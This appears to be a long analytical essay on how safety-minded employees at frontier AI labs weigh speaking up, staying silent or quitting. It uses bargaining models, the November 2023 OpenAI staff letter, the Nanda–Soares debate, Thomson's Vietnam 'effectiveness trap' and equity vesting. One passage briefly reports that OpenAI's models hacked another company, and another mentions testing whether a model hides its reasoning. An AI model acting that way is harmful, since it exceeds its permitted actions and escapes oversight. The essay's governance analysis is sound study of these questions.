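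Both situations arise at a frontier lab. A researcher who finds a bug in a safety test can report it without any bargaining power, and her managers will probably thank her. The game models the other situation, where managers understand her objection but would still rather release the model early.

### A worked example

Suppose that speaking costs the researcher 0.2 and that keeping her is worth 1.5 to the company.

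| *E* | If she leaves | If she stays silent | If she speaks | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | Speaks, and the company responds |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Stays silent |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | Leaves without speaking |

With *E* at 0.5, the company would get 1 by ignoring her and 1.5 by responding, so it restores the longer testing period. Now suppose leaving would also make her lose something worth 0.7 to her, such as unvested equity (shares she forfeits if she leaves before a set date), so *E* falls to −0.2. The company now knows she will stay, and it would get 2.5 by ignoring her, so there is no point in her speaking.

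When *E* is 0.9, her outside offer is so good that she leaves without arguing, although she would have won. The company gets 1 instead of 1.5. If it had cut the cost of speaking to 0.05, she would have got 0.95 by speaking and stayed. A company that depends on its researchers therefore has a selfish reason to make internal objections easy, at least for the people with the best offers.

### Why silence does not show contentment

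The researcher with an *E* of −0.2 has the same opinion about testing as the one with an *E* of 0.5. They differ only in what they would gain or lose by leaving. If the first researcher says nothing, an outsider can't distinguish her from a colleague who thinks the shorter testing period is fine.

We also can't tell from her silence how much the company needs her, because a company ignores people who can't leave whether *L* is 0.5 or 5. Clark and colleagues argue that the East German protests of 1989, which began once people could leave through Hungary, showed that a seemingly self-sufficient government had needed its citizens all along. A lab whose employees stay quiet could be similarly fragile if a rival began making them generous offers.

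In a longer version of the game, the company first decides whether to make the unpopular change. If it depends on employees who could leave, it doesn't make the change, because it would have to reverse the change or lose them. The most powerful employees then never have to speak. For example, a lab might drop a plan because its managers know that six senior researchers would resign over it, and there would be no memo or letter. Counting protests would therefore underestimate how much influence employees have.

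### Voice as a share in decisions

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) had already set out a different game, in which voice means organising to win a share in decisions. Leaders and members divide a benefit of total size 1. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders get *b*, where *a* + *b* < 1, so both sides can gain by staying together. The leaders make unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer of *a*, just enough to keep them. Organising reduces the members' payoff by *w*, but it lets them bargain as a group and split the gain from staying together equally with the leaders. This gives them (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 before subtracting *w*. They organise when *w* is less than the increase in their share, (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

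For example, suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.25. The staff get 0.3 if they don't organise and 0.6 if they do, so they organise and have 0.35 left after subtracting *w*. If outside offers improve and *a* rises to 0.5, they get 0.5 without organising and 0.7 with it. The gain of 0.2 is less than *w*, so they don't organise. They speak less than before but are better off. Easy exit can therefore discourage people from speaking up, even though it strengthens anyone who is already bargaining.

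Organising is also less worthwhile when leaders can easily do without the members. Gehlbach points to Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. Many of their employers dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from resignations.

The model also separates two things that people call loyalty. Loyalty that makes leaving painful lowers *a*. In the example, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the staff organise but leaves them with 0.35 instead of 0.5, because the leaders can exploit their reluctance to leave. Loyalty that makes people more willing to fight for the organisation lowers *w*, which benefits them whenever they organise.

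Gehlbach concluded that leaders whose interests conflict with their members' always want to make voice harder. The worked example above suggested that a company can gain by making it easier. The results differ because Gehlbach's leaders know exactly what it takes to keep everyone, so they never lose a member who says nothing. Managers who can be surprised by a resignation have more reason to want to hear complaints before employees quit.

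### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees made the clearest joint exit threat at any frontier lab. On Friday the 17th, the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories warned that they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and president Greg Brockman, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Altman was back by the end of Tuesday.

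Leaving had become unusually attractive. Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and court documents examined by GeekWire show that it estimated that hiring the staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. Staying had also become less attractive, because employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that sale almost certain to fall through without Altman. Each signature made staying less appealing for everyone else, since a job at a company that has lost most of its staff isn't worth much. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

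It was less clear whether the board depended on the staff, because its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to the company's survival. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that Helen Toner, another director, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). A director who believed that could have let all 770 employees go. Sutskever did not believe it at the time, and he later testified that he signed the staff letter to try to save the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

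Besides the threat, the board faced pressure from investors, some of whom were considering writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. So the episode fits the game well, but we can't tell from it whether the letter would have worked alone.

I think it is mostly wrong to read the letter as a vote against the board's concerns about safety. The board's public statement was about honesty and mentioned no safety decision. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) recounts that Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of lying and of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AI. But he sent it only to the independent directors, so most signatories had probably never read it.

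People also signed for different reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a jury she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety (a trial report carried by SarkariForms). One employee said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Toner said employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics (Gizmodo). She isn't a neutral witness, because she had voted to dismiss him. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, also reported pressure to sign, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*.

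Once 97% of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter, anyone afraid of standing out had a reason to sign too, because the few who hadn't signed were conspicuous. The letter is therefore weaker evidence that staff were content than it first appears.

The letter shows that the staff of a frontier lab can force out most of its board when they can all leave together, but not that they could do the same over safety. In 2023 their demand was in line with their financial interests, whereas a demand for slower releases might lower the value of their shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to a competitor. A company with that worry will pay a great deal for people who want to keep building the same products, but it might pay much less for people who insist on building them more slowly.

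The result may have weakened internal voice on safety. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell testified she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Late in 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which worked on preparing for advanced AI, and she left.

### When the company cannot tell who would leave

The basic game assumes that the company knows *E*, but OpenAI's board did not. Some current and former employees later said that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. If the board had been certain of this and had expected the bluffers to stay, it could have ignored them.

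An employee whom the company badly needs can win a response even when the company doubts her threat to leave. Let *q* be the probability the company assigns to her leaving if she speaks and is ignored. Responding gives the company *L*. Ignoring her gives it 1 if she leaves and 1 + *L* if she stays, which averages 1 + (1 − *q*)*L*. Responding is therefore better when *q* is greater than 1/*L*. If *L* is 1.5, the company has to think it more than 67% likely that she would leave. If *L* is 4, anything above 25% is enough.

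Clark and colleagues advise people not to reveal that they can't afford to leave. This is harder for an employee than for a citizen, because her employer knows her salary and when her shares vest.

The employee may also misjudge whether the company depends on her. If she has a credible exit threat and puts the probability that it does at *r*, she speaks when *r* is greater than *c*/(1 − *E*). With *c* at 0.2 and *E* at 0.5, she speaks only if she is more than 40% confident. Otherwise she leaves without speaking, and the company loses her even if it would have listened.

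The game uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why people speak and get nowhere, as the 580 or more Google employees did when they asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. With perfect information, the game predicts that they would not have written. But this explanation assumes that *c*, the cost of speaking, is always positive. Hirschman had come to think that people sometimes find protest rewarding, and if *c* is negative, an employee will speak even when she is sure that nobody will listen.

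### One researcher and a whole team

*L* is usually small for one person at a company with thousands of employees. Suppose each researcher is worth 0.3 to the lab, and the lab gains 1 from shorter testing however many people object. One researcher who threatens to leave will fail, because 0.3 is less than 1. Four who would leave together are worth 1.2, so the lab gives way. The real effect could be larger, because nobody is left to teach the replacements if everyone who understands a training system resigns at once.

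It is hard to get the four to act together. Clark and colleagues set this problem aside, and Gehlbach assumes that people organise whenever doing so would benefit them as a group. In practice, each of the four has to believe that the other three would leave. The lab can also make one of them a better offer. If that person accepts, the remaining three are worth 0.9 between them, and the threat fails.

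OpenAI's employees avoided most of this difficulty in 2023 because Microsoft offered jobs to all of them at once. Safety-minded staff are usually a minority spread across several teams, and some have much better outside offers than others. So a threat from one team the company can't do without may be stronger than a petition from many more people who are easier to replace.

### Adding a public audience

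The game has only two players, so it can't distinguish internal from public voice. The following extension, which isn't part of Clark and colleagues' model, adds an audience of customers, regulators and potential recruits. Let *k* be the employee's loss from speaking publicly, which will usually be larger than *c*. Let *D* be the extra damage to the company if it ignores a public objection instead of giving way.

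*D* has to be *extra* damage, because an embarrassing article that does the same harm whatever the company does next gives managers no reason to change their minds. For the same reason, Clark and colleagues left out of their basic game the harm that voice does to the government.

If the employee would leave when ignored, the company now gives way when *L* + *D* is greater than 1. If she would stay, it compares *L* with 1 + *L* − *D*. The *L*s cancel, so it gives way when *D* is greater than 1. An employee who can't leave and is easy to replace can therefore still win if enough other people care about what she says. In this version of the game, Hirschman is right that voice can work without exit.

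The researcher with an *E* of −0.2, whom the company could safely ignore before, now speaks if *k* is 0.6 and *D* is 1.3. The company gets 1.2 by ignoring her and 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. She ends up with 0.4, compared with 0 from silence. If *D* were only 0.8, the company would ignore her, so she would stay silent. She would also stay silent if *k* were above 1, however large *D* was, because she would end up with less than 0 even if the company gave way.

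The extension suggests a second reason why employees criticise military contracts more readily than safety testing. Employees can criticise a contract without revealing secrets, which lowers *k*, and outsiders can also judge the contract for themselves, which raises *D*. Outsiders usually can't check a claim that a lab tested a model too briefly.

The audience can affect the outcome even if the researcher never goes public. Suppose she objects internally, and her managers know that if they ignored her, she would go public and they would have to give way. They may as well give way now and avoid the embarrassment. But the threat works only while *k* is below 1, so a company that wants to ignore its critics has good reason to raise *k* by making it more damaging for employees to speak publicly.

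*D* can also be negative. Managers may worry that giving way to one public campaign will soon lead to another, or they may hate being seen to lose. If *L* is 1.5 and *D* is −0.7, *L* + *D* is 0.8, so a company that would have given way to the researcher in private refuses once her objection is in the newspapers.

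## Influence inside the company as a reason for public silence

If a researcher's managers would yield to her objection in private but resist it once it reached the newspapers, she has an obvious reason to avoid reporters. The reason is stronger if she expects to argue with the same managers many more times, because public criticism could weaken her position in every later argument. Many safety-minded staff explain their public silence this way. Because they can be proud of this reason, unlike fear or money, it deserves a careful check.

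### The case for staying quiet outside

People inside a lab learn about a model months before the public does, while the lab can still change the model's training or testing. They also know which decisions are coming up and who will make them. An outsider with the same worries usually hears of a decision too late to affect it.

The fullest public argument about what lab staff should do with this position took place in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. Two people argued that employees who would prefer an international ban on superhuman AI to the current race should say so publicly, and could do so while keeping their jobs. The two contributors also wanted labs to promise not to retaliate, and urged the wider AI safety community to distrust the motives of people who joined labs and stayed quiet. Staff from several labs replied.

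Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed *A Right to Warn* by name, made the best case for restraint. He reasoned that if he called for a ban and nobody noticed, it would achieve nothing. If people did notice, some colleagues would be annoyed at the trouble it might cause the lab, and he would lose influence. Though not much worried about being fired, he feared that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", so that colleagues who had said nothing would lose influence too. He thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety resignations at OpenAI and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman.

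Nanda also thinks that managers at large companies let employees talk to journalists or go on podcasts partly because they trust them not to say anything that would make an embarrassing headline. He said communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. In his view, a researcher who called the race insane in an interview would probably only lose permission to give more, though one who kept giving interviews against instructions might be risking her job. He considered an unauthorised interview much more serious than an alarming post on social media, which may be one reason employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised the Pentagon contracts on X.

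He also argued that some colleagues will listen to an insider even if the press office won't. The people who approve interviews are there to protect the company's image, so it would be a mistake to judge the rest of the company by them. A safety researcher spends her time with engineers who might adopt a safer training technique, security staff, the people who choose the company's policy positions, and the few executives who make the biggest decisions.

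Finally, some safety work can only happen inside the company. A researcher who wants to test whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning needs access to that model, and her results may be useful even if she never wins an internal argument.

Nate Soares replied that Nanda was leaving out a harmful effect on policymakers, who look to lab researchers for a signal of how dangerous the situation is. If they hear only cheerful interviews about technical progress, they conclude that somebody has things under control, and Soares said several elected officials had reacted this way. He wanted researchers only to mention in passing, before or after the technical conversation, that they thought the world should stop. Nanda accepted that people who had heard his recent podcast interview might draw wrong conclusions from what he left out, but he thought the risk was worth taking. Soares conceded that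 a little-known researcher could probably do more good by trying to change opinion inside the lab than by speaking publicly.

Nanda refused partly because he thought a ban was politically hopeless, which is ordinary disagreement rather than silence in the sense used here. He also didn't want researchers to keep quiet about everything, and he later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Another participant, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This person often told colleagues so and found little social penalty for it, but did not expect the same at other labs.

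### Officials who doubted the Vietnam War

The same reasoning was common in the US government in the 1960s. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He had been one of them while working as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966.

Officials often talked about "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made others listen. The most damaging rumor colleagues could spread about an official was that he was starting to lose his effectiveness. To keep it, he had to choose which issues to fight over, and he was always tempted to give way on the current one so that he would have influence on later ones. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It also deterred officials from resigning in protest, because anyone who left gave up even a marginal chance of preventing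 something bad.

The trap kept people quiet inside the government as well as in public. Lab researchers tend to say they stay silent in public so that they can speak freely to their managers. Many of Thomson's officials also stayed silent in public, but they said little to their superiors either. Even some who were rich, famous and near the end of their careers kept quiet to avoid losing their connection with power.

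Other doubters did speak up, and their colleagues made them feel welcome. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. At each stage, his colleagues invited him to make his case and then escalated the war anyway. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

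The government also used its doubters to calm the public, since officials who shared the critics' worries seemed best placed to reassure them. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his time on public relations, including long meetings with angry Quakers and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

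Doubters who resisted domestication could fare worse. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Paul Kattenburg, the State Department's leading expert on Vietnam, persisted in his doubts and ended up in a consular post in Guyana. Ball left in 1966 and kept the full extent of his disagreement to himself.

Hirschman used Thomson's account in chapter 8 of his 1970 book, where he asked why officials who opposed the war so rarely resigned over it. He argued that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so his colleagues can discount what he says in advance. They also tolerate him only if he remains a member of the team, which means giving up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. In the bargaining model, *q*, the probability his superiors assign to his leaving if they ignore him, has fallen to about zero, so they can ignore him however much they value him.

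### How far the parallel holds

A lab can domesticate its critics too. The head of a safety team might object at every release review and be heard respectfully each time, while the lab still releases every model on schedule. The team has had its say and the executives feel they have been careful, much as Ball and his colleagues did. Safety researchers can also reassure outsiders, as Thomson's colleague reassured the Quakers. A sincere researcher is more reassuring than a press officer, even if she doesn't mean to be. Soares argued that the companies use alignment research as one of their main justifications for carrying on, so the researchers' apparent approval is very useful to them.

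But the two situations differ. Thomson's doubters could mostly offer only advice, which achieved nothing if nobody took it. A lab researcher may invent a better safety test that her own lab and its competitors keep using even if she loses every argument about release dates. Thomson also thought American officials were reluctant to resign partly because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to return to. A researcher can often do similar work at a rival lab or a non-profit, so the trap should affect her less.

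Some lab executives also say publicly that they share their critics' fears, which was hardly true of the men running the war. This ought to make the executives easier to persuade. It may also make dissenters easier to domesticate, because a manager who agrees that the danger is terrible but says a worse company would otherwise take the lead is harder to argue with than one who denies the danger.

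The last difference favours speaking out. Newspapers covered the war every day, so an official who denounced it mostly added his authority to arguments people had already heard. By contrast, outsiders know very little about unreleased models, so an employee can tell them things they could not learn otherwise, though she may break a confidentiality agreement by doing so.

Thomson's essay is one participant's account of a policy that failed. He conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. If quiet doubters had persuaded another president not to go to war, their success might never have been the subject of an essay.

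### A break-even rule

The argument for silence rests on a comparison. Speaking publicly pays if its expected effect is greater than the inside influence it destroys:

*pB* > *sI*.

Here *p* is the chance that public criticism changes the company's policy, and *B* is the good the change would do. *I* is the good the researcher can expect to do through her influence inside the company if she stays silent in public, and *s* is the share of that influence she would lose by speaking. The rule leaves out her salary and any punishment because it concerns only what does the most good.

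Suppose, with invented numbers, that she expects to have a say in ten more releases, and each time has a 3% chance of persuading her managers to lengthen the testing period. If each longer testing period counts as 1, her inside influence is worth 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Criticizing the company publicly would halve that influence, a loss of 0.15. It would also have a 1% chance of lengthening the testing period for all ten releases, which is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. She therefore does slightly more good by keeping quiet.

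The answer changes easily. Each row below alters one estimate and leaves the others as they were.

| Estimate | Gain from speaking | Influence lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 0.15 | Keep quiet |
| Speaking destroys a quarter of her influence | 0.10 | 0.075 | Speak |
| Speaking destroys all of it | 0.10 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |
| Her chance of winning inside is 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.015 | Speak |
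| Her chance of winning inside is 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Keep quiet |
| The chance that public criticism works is 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.15 | Keep quiet |
| The chance that public criticism works is 5% | 0.50 | 0.15 | Speak |

People on both sides talk a lot about *s*, how badly managers would react. It matters, but its effect is limited because she can't lose more than all of her influence. The two chances of success matter more. A sensible person could put either at 0.1% or at 10%, and an error that large outweighs everything else. In this example the number of releases cancels out, so she should speak if *p* is more than half her chance of winning an argument inside. Nanda and Soares disagreed mostly about these chances.

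An employee can't learn much about her influence from her own record. If her true chance of winning an argument is 3%, she has a 54% chance of losing 20 in a row, so 20 defeats don't show that she lacks influence. The chance of an unbroken run of defeats falls below 5% only after about 100 arguments. People who like their jobs also have a motive to prefer the higher estimate of their chances.

Her safety work counts in the calculation only to the extent that it would go undone without her. If somebody nearly as good would replace her, the loss from her departure is the difference between their work, minus whatever she would achieve elsewhere. If that loss is 0.5 and she has a 10% chance of losing her job for speaking publicly, the expected loss is another 0.05. It would be much larger for the only person at a lab who understands a particular test.

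The value of *s* also depends on what she says. She would lose almost no influence by signing a statement her chief executive has signed, but might lose most of it by attacking next month's release. The rule therefore favours general warnings about the industry, which is roughly what employees produce. Some go further, however. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a political fund set up partly to counter one that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported. Either they expected to lose little influence or they thought the cause was worth the loss.

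### Waiting for a better moment

The rule misleads someone who applies it afresh every year. Suppose the researcher decides this spring to save her influence for something more important. By next spring she has been promoted, so she has more influence to lose. The next model is also more powerful, so the coming decisions seem to matter more than the present one, and she waits again. Each decision to wait looks sensible, but if she keeps waiting she never uses the influence she has saved, in public or in private.

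One of the two contributors who began the LessWrong debate described asking friends at labs to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than the race. The friends would raise one difficulty after another and then suggest talking about it again in a few months. Thomson similarly remembered that he and his colleagues got through 1965 and 1966 by telling themselves that they would "be in a conference in six months". Hirschman noticed that the more harm an organisation does, the surer its unhappy members become that they must stay to prevent the worst.

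An employee can also lose influence before using it. If a researcher has a 30% chance each year of losing hers to a reorganisation or the departure of the executive who listens to her, she has a 34% chance of still having it after three years. Her influence would have to grow by 43% a year while she kept it to make waiting as worthwhile as using it now.

A risk of that size is plausible at OpenAI. The company set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and disbanded it the following May. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety while the company merged safety with research. The merger might give safety staff more say over research or less, but anyone whose influence depended on Heidecke has to rebuild it. The *Financial Times* then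 reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The people she hopes to persuade may also become harder to convince. Thomson thought a confident official might change his mind early in a series of decisions, but that changing it later would mean repudiating everything he had already approved. An executive who has released five models after short testing periods is in much the same position.

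Waiting is not always an excuse. One participant in the LessWrong debate had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and now thought the letter premature. The participant argued that early calls could use up political goodwill, and that there would soon be better evidence that models were misaligned. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted its signatures a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, which gives this view some support. But someone who is really waiting for evidence can write down in advance what evidence would make her speak. If that evidence appears and she finds a new reason to wait, a lack of evidence may not have been her real reason for staying silent.

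### When everyone makes the same calculation

Twenty researchers could each follow the rule correctly and still produce a bad result collectively. Suppose all twenty are in the same position as the researcher in the table's first row. Each would gain 0.1 and lose 0.15 by speaking alone, so nobody speaks.

Now suppose that all twenty speak together. If their chances of success add up, they have a 20% chance of lengthening the testing period for ten releases, which is worth 2. They lose 20 × 0.15 = 3 in influence, so they were right to keep quiet, both individually and as a group. Large numbers alone therefore don't support the common argument that each person's silence does little harm but everyone's does a lot.

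Speaking out together works if twenty researchers have more than twenty times the influence of one. A legislator can attribute one researcher's worry to temperament, but that is harder to do when twenty from the same lab share it. If speaking together raises the chance of success to 40%, the gain is 4, which outweighs the loss of 3. The loss would probably shrink too, because a lab can't easily exclude twenty researchers from its meetings and still do the research.

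Soares and Nanda disagreed about how much lab employees could achieve by speaking out. Soares thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually their executives, to talk about stopping. Nanda expected that even if half of all lab safety staff spoke out, the public would see one more group of experts who disagreed with each other. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees had called for everything to shut down. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show who was right, because its 1,134 signatories asked for much less than a shutdown and two of their employers supported them.

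Soares thought that policymakers would take notice if all alignment researchers resigned at once and said why. Nanda replied that the effect might be smaller than Soares imagined. Many people at labs train models to follow instructions that are hard to specify, and few of them would leave. A company could truthfully tell a politician that those who stayed were working on alignment.

Each researcher's decision to speak also depends on what the others do. As with signatures on an open letter, the first person to speak risks the most and persuades the fewest people, so each researcher can be right to wait for the others. Researchers could address this by promising each other to speak once enough of them had agreed to. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium came close to describing this solution. This person would probably have quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs had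 felt the same way, but did not expect enough of them to act on similar reasoning.

### When internal voice has worked and when it has failed

The best-documented recent success of internal pressure at a frontier lab concerned a political donation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) recounts that Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. They had paid half of it by the spring of 2026. Staff objected, and an employee told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, about a tense meeting in May at which colleagues pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's connection to the fund.

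OpenAI's first concession was to state publicly that it did not direct the fund's activities or have any view into its operations. Around that time, on 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. At least one alignment researcher, Jason Wolfe, welcomed the statement, although he disliked much of what he had heard about the fund. The statement did not take any money away from the fund. At the end of September, however, Brockman told staff he had no plans to pay the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

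Employees clearly mattered here, but not through internal voice alone. Seven of them had already funded the other side, and journalists had been writing about the dispute for months. The threat of exit may also have helped. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper, attributed the retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. The bargaining model predicts that a company will give way under this combination of pressures. The concession also required fairly little of OpenAI, since the money was Brockman's and no model release was delayed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a wider revolt at their companies, but winning a dispute over a donation is only weak evidence that they could win one over training or release.

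The clearest failure concerned computing power for safety research, which is much closer to what safety-minded staff want. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share of the company's budget for computing power, which was revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. One source told Kahn that the shortage had prevented the team's more ambitious research, although the team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

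The promise was easier to evade than it sounded, because nobody told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The 20% also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later tripled, the team's share would fall below 7%. Tech Brew reported that a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

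The team failed despite having a voice inside the company. It had asked repeatedly for computing power, and it was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. Leike also complained to the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue above everything else, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. Most of Kahn's sources traced the worst of the trouble to November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win an argument about chips. One source disagreed, telling Kahn that the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, Sutskever's support had not secured the computing power, and the team's influence depended heavily on him. Leike made his criticism public only after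 he resigned in May 2024.

Nobody can say whether a public complaint in the autumn of 2023 would have helped the team. Outsiders can easily understand a broken numerical promise, so ignoring the complaint would have embarrassed OpenAI more than ignoring most complaints about safety. But the promise's vague terms would have given the company an answer, and a public quarrel might have ended the team sooner. It is clearer that the leaders' influence inside the company turned out to be worth less than the team's members had reason to expect when they joined.

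Other cases are harder to classify. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and introduced safety monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power required. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise. Safety staff may have argued for these changes for months and finally won, or executives may have decided on them themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Outsiders would see a company announcement in either case, so they can't easily tell which happened.

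This makes it hard to judge how often internal voice works. A researcher who talks her lab out of a dangerous experiment leaves nothing for a journalist to find, and she usually can't mention it without revealing the experiment. Her managers may not want to admit that they considered it. People who lose such arguments are more likely to resign and explain why, as Leike did. Outsiders therefore hear about a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Even the successful campaign over Brockman's donation became known in detail partly because somebody leaked internal messages.

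Insiders can make the opposite mistake. Someone who argued for a longer testing period and got one will probably think she caused it, although her managers might have lengthened it anyway. She could check by writing down, before each decision, what she expects to happen if she says nothing, and later comparing her notes with the outcomes. One person would need years to collect enough cases, but fifty colleagues who each kept notes on two separate decisions would have a hundred.

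## How equity raises the cost of speaking and leaving

Much of a researcher's pay at a frontier lab is equity, a stake in the company, and many OpenAI employees have earned more in equity than in salary. Resigning in protest can cost such a person several million dollars, and criticising the company in public can put the same money at risk. She would bear that loss even if she left her own pay out of the calculation when deciding what would do the most good.

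### From grant to cash

A new employee receives a grant, which is a promise of shares or of options (rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now). The equity vests, or becomes hers, in instalments over several years, commonly four, and she forfeits whatever hasn't vested when she leaves. Many companies also make her wait for the first instalment. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, left with no Anthropic equity. OpenAI had already cut its wait from a year to six months when the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that the company was abolishing it for new hires.

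Employees with vested shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in such a sale (36氪, *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元*, 2026). About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Only employees who had held their shares for two years could sell, which excluded recent hires. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion before either company listed (Wilson, *AI liquidity*, 2026). OpenAI then completed another sale of about $7 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion (李, *IPO前再套现*).

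Once a company lists on a stock exchange, staff normally can't sell most of their shares straight away. They have agreed to a lock-up, a temporary ban on sales that keeps them from flooding the market. A federal rule also makes holders of some staff shares wait 90 days, according to *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model prospectus from the law firm Cooley.

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its lock-up ends in stages, which the table lists based on MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

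| Date | Who can sell, or how much |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders: up to 315 million shares in all |
| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | Up to 303, 303, 353 and 353 million further shares |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion more |
| By mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | Most holders are free of the lock-up |
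| By mid-November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | The founders are free of it |

The first-day allowance was capped at 10% of what the group held under lock-up, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The winter instalments include non-voting shares, which mostly belong to business partners. Many employees therefore cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) explains.

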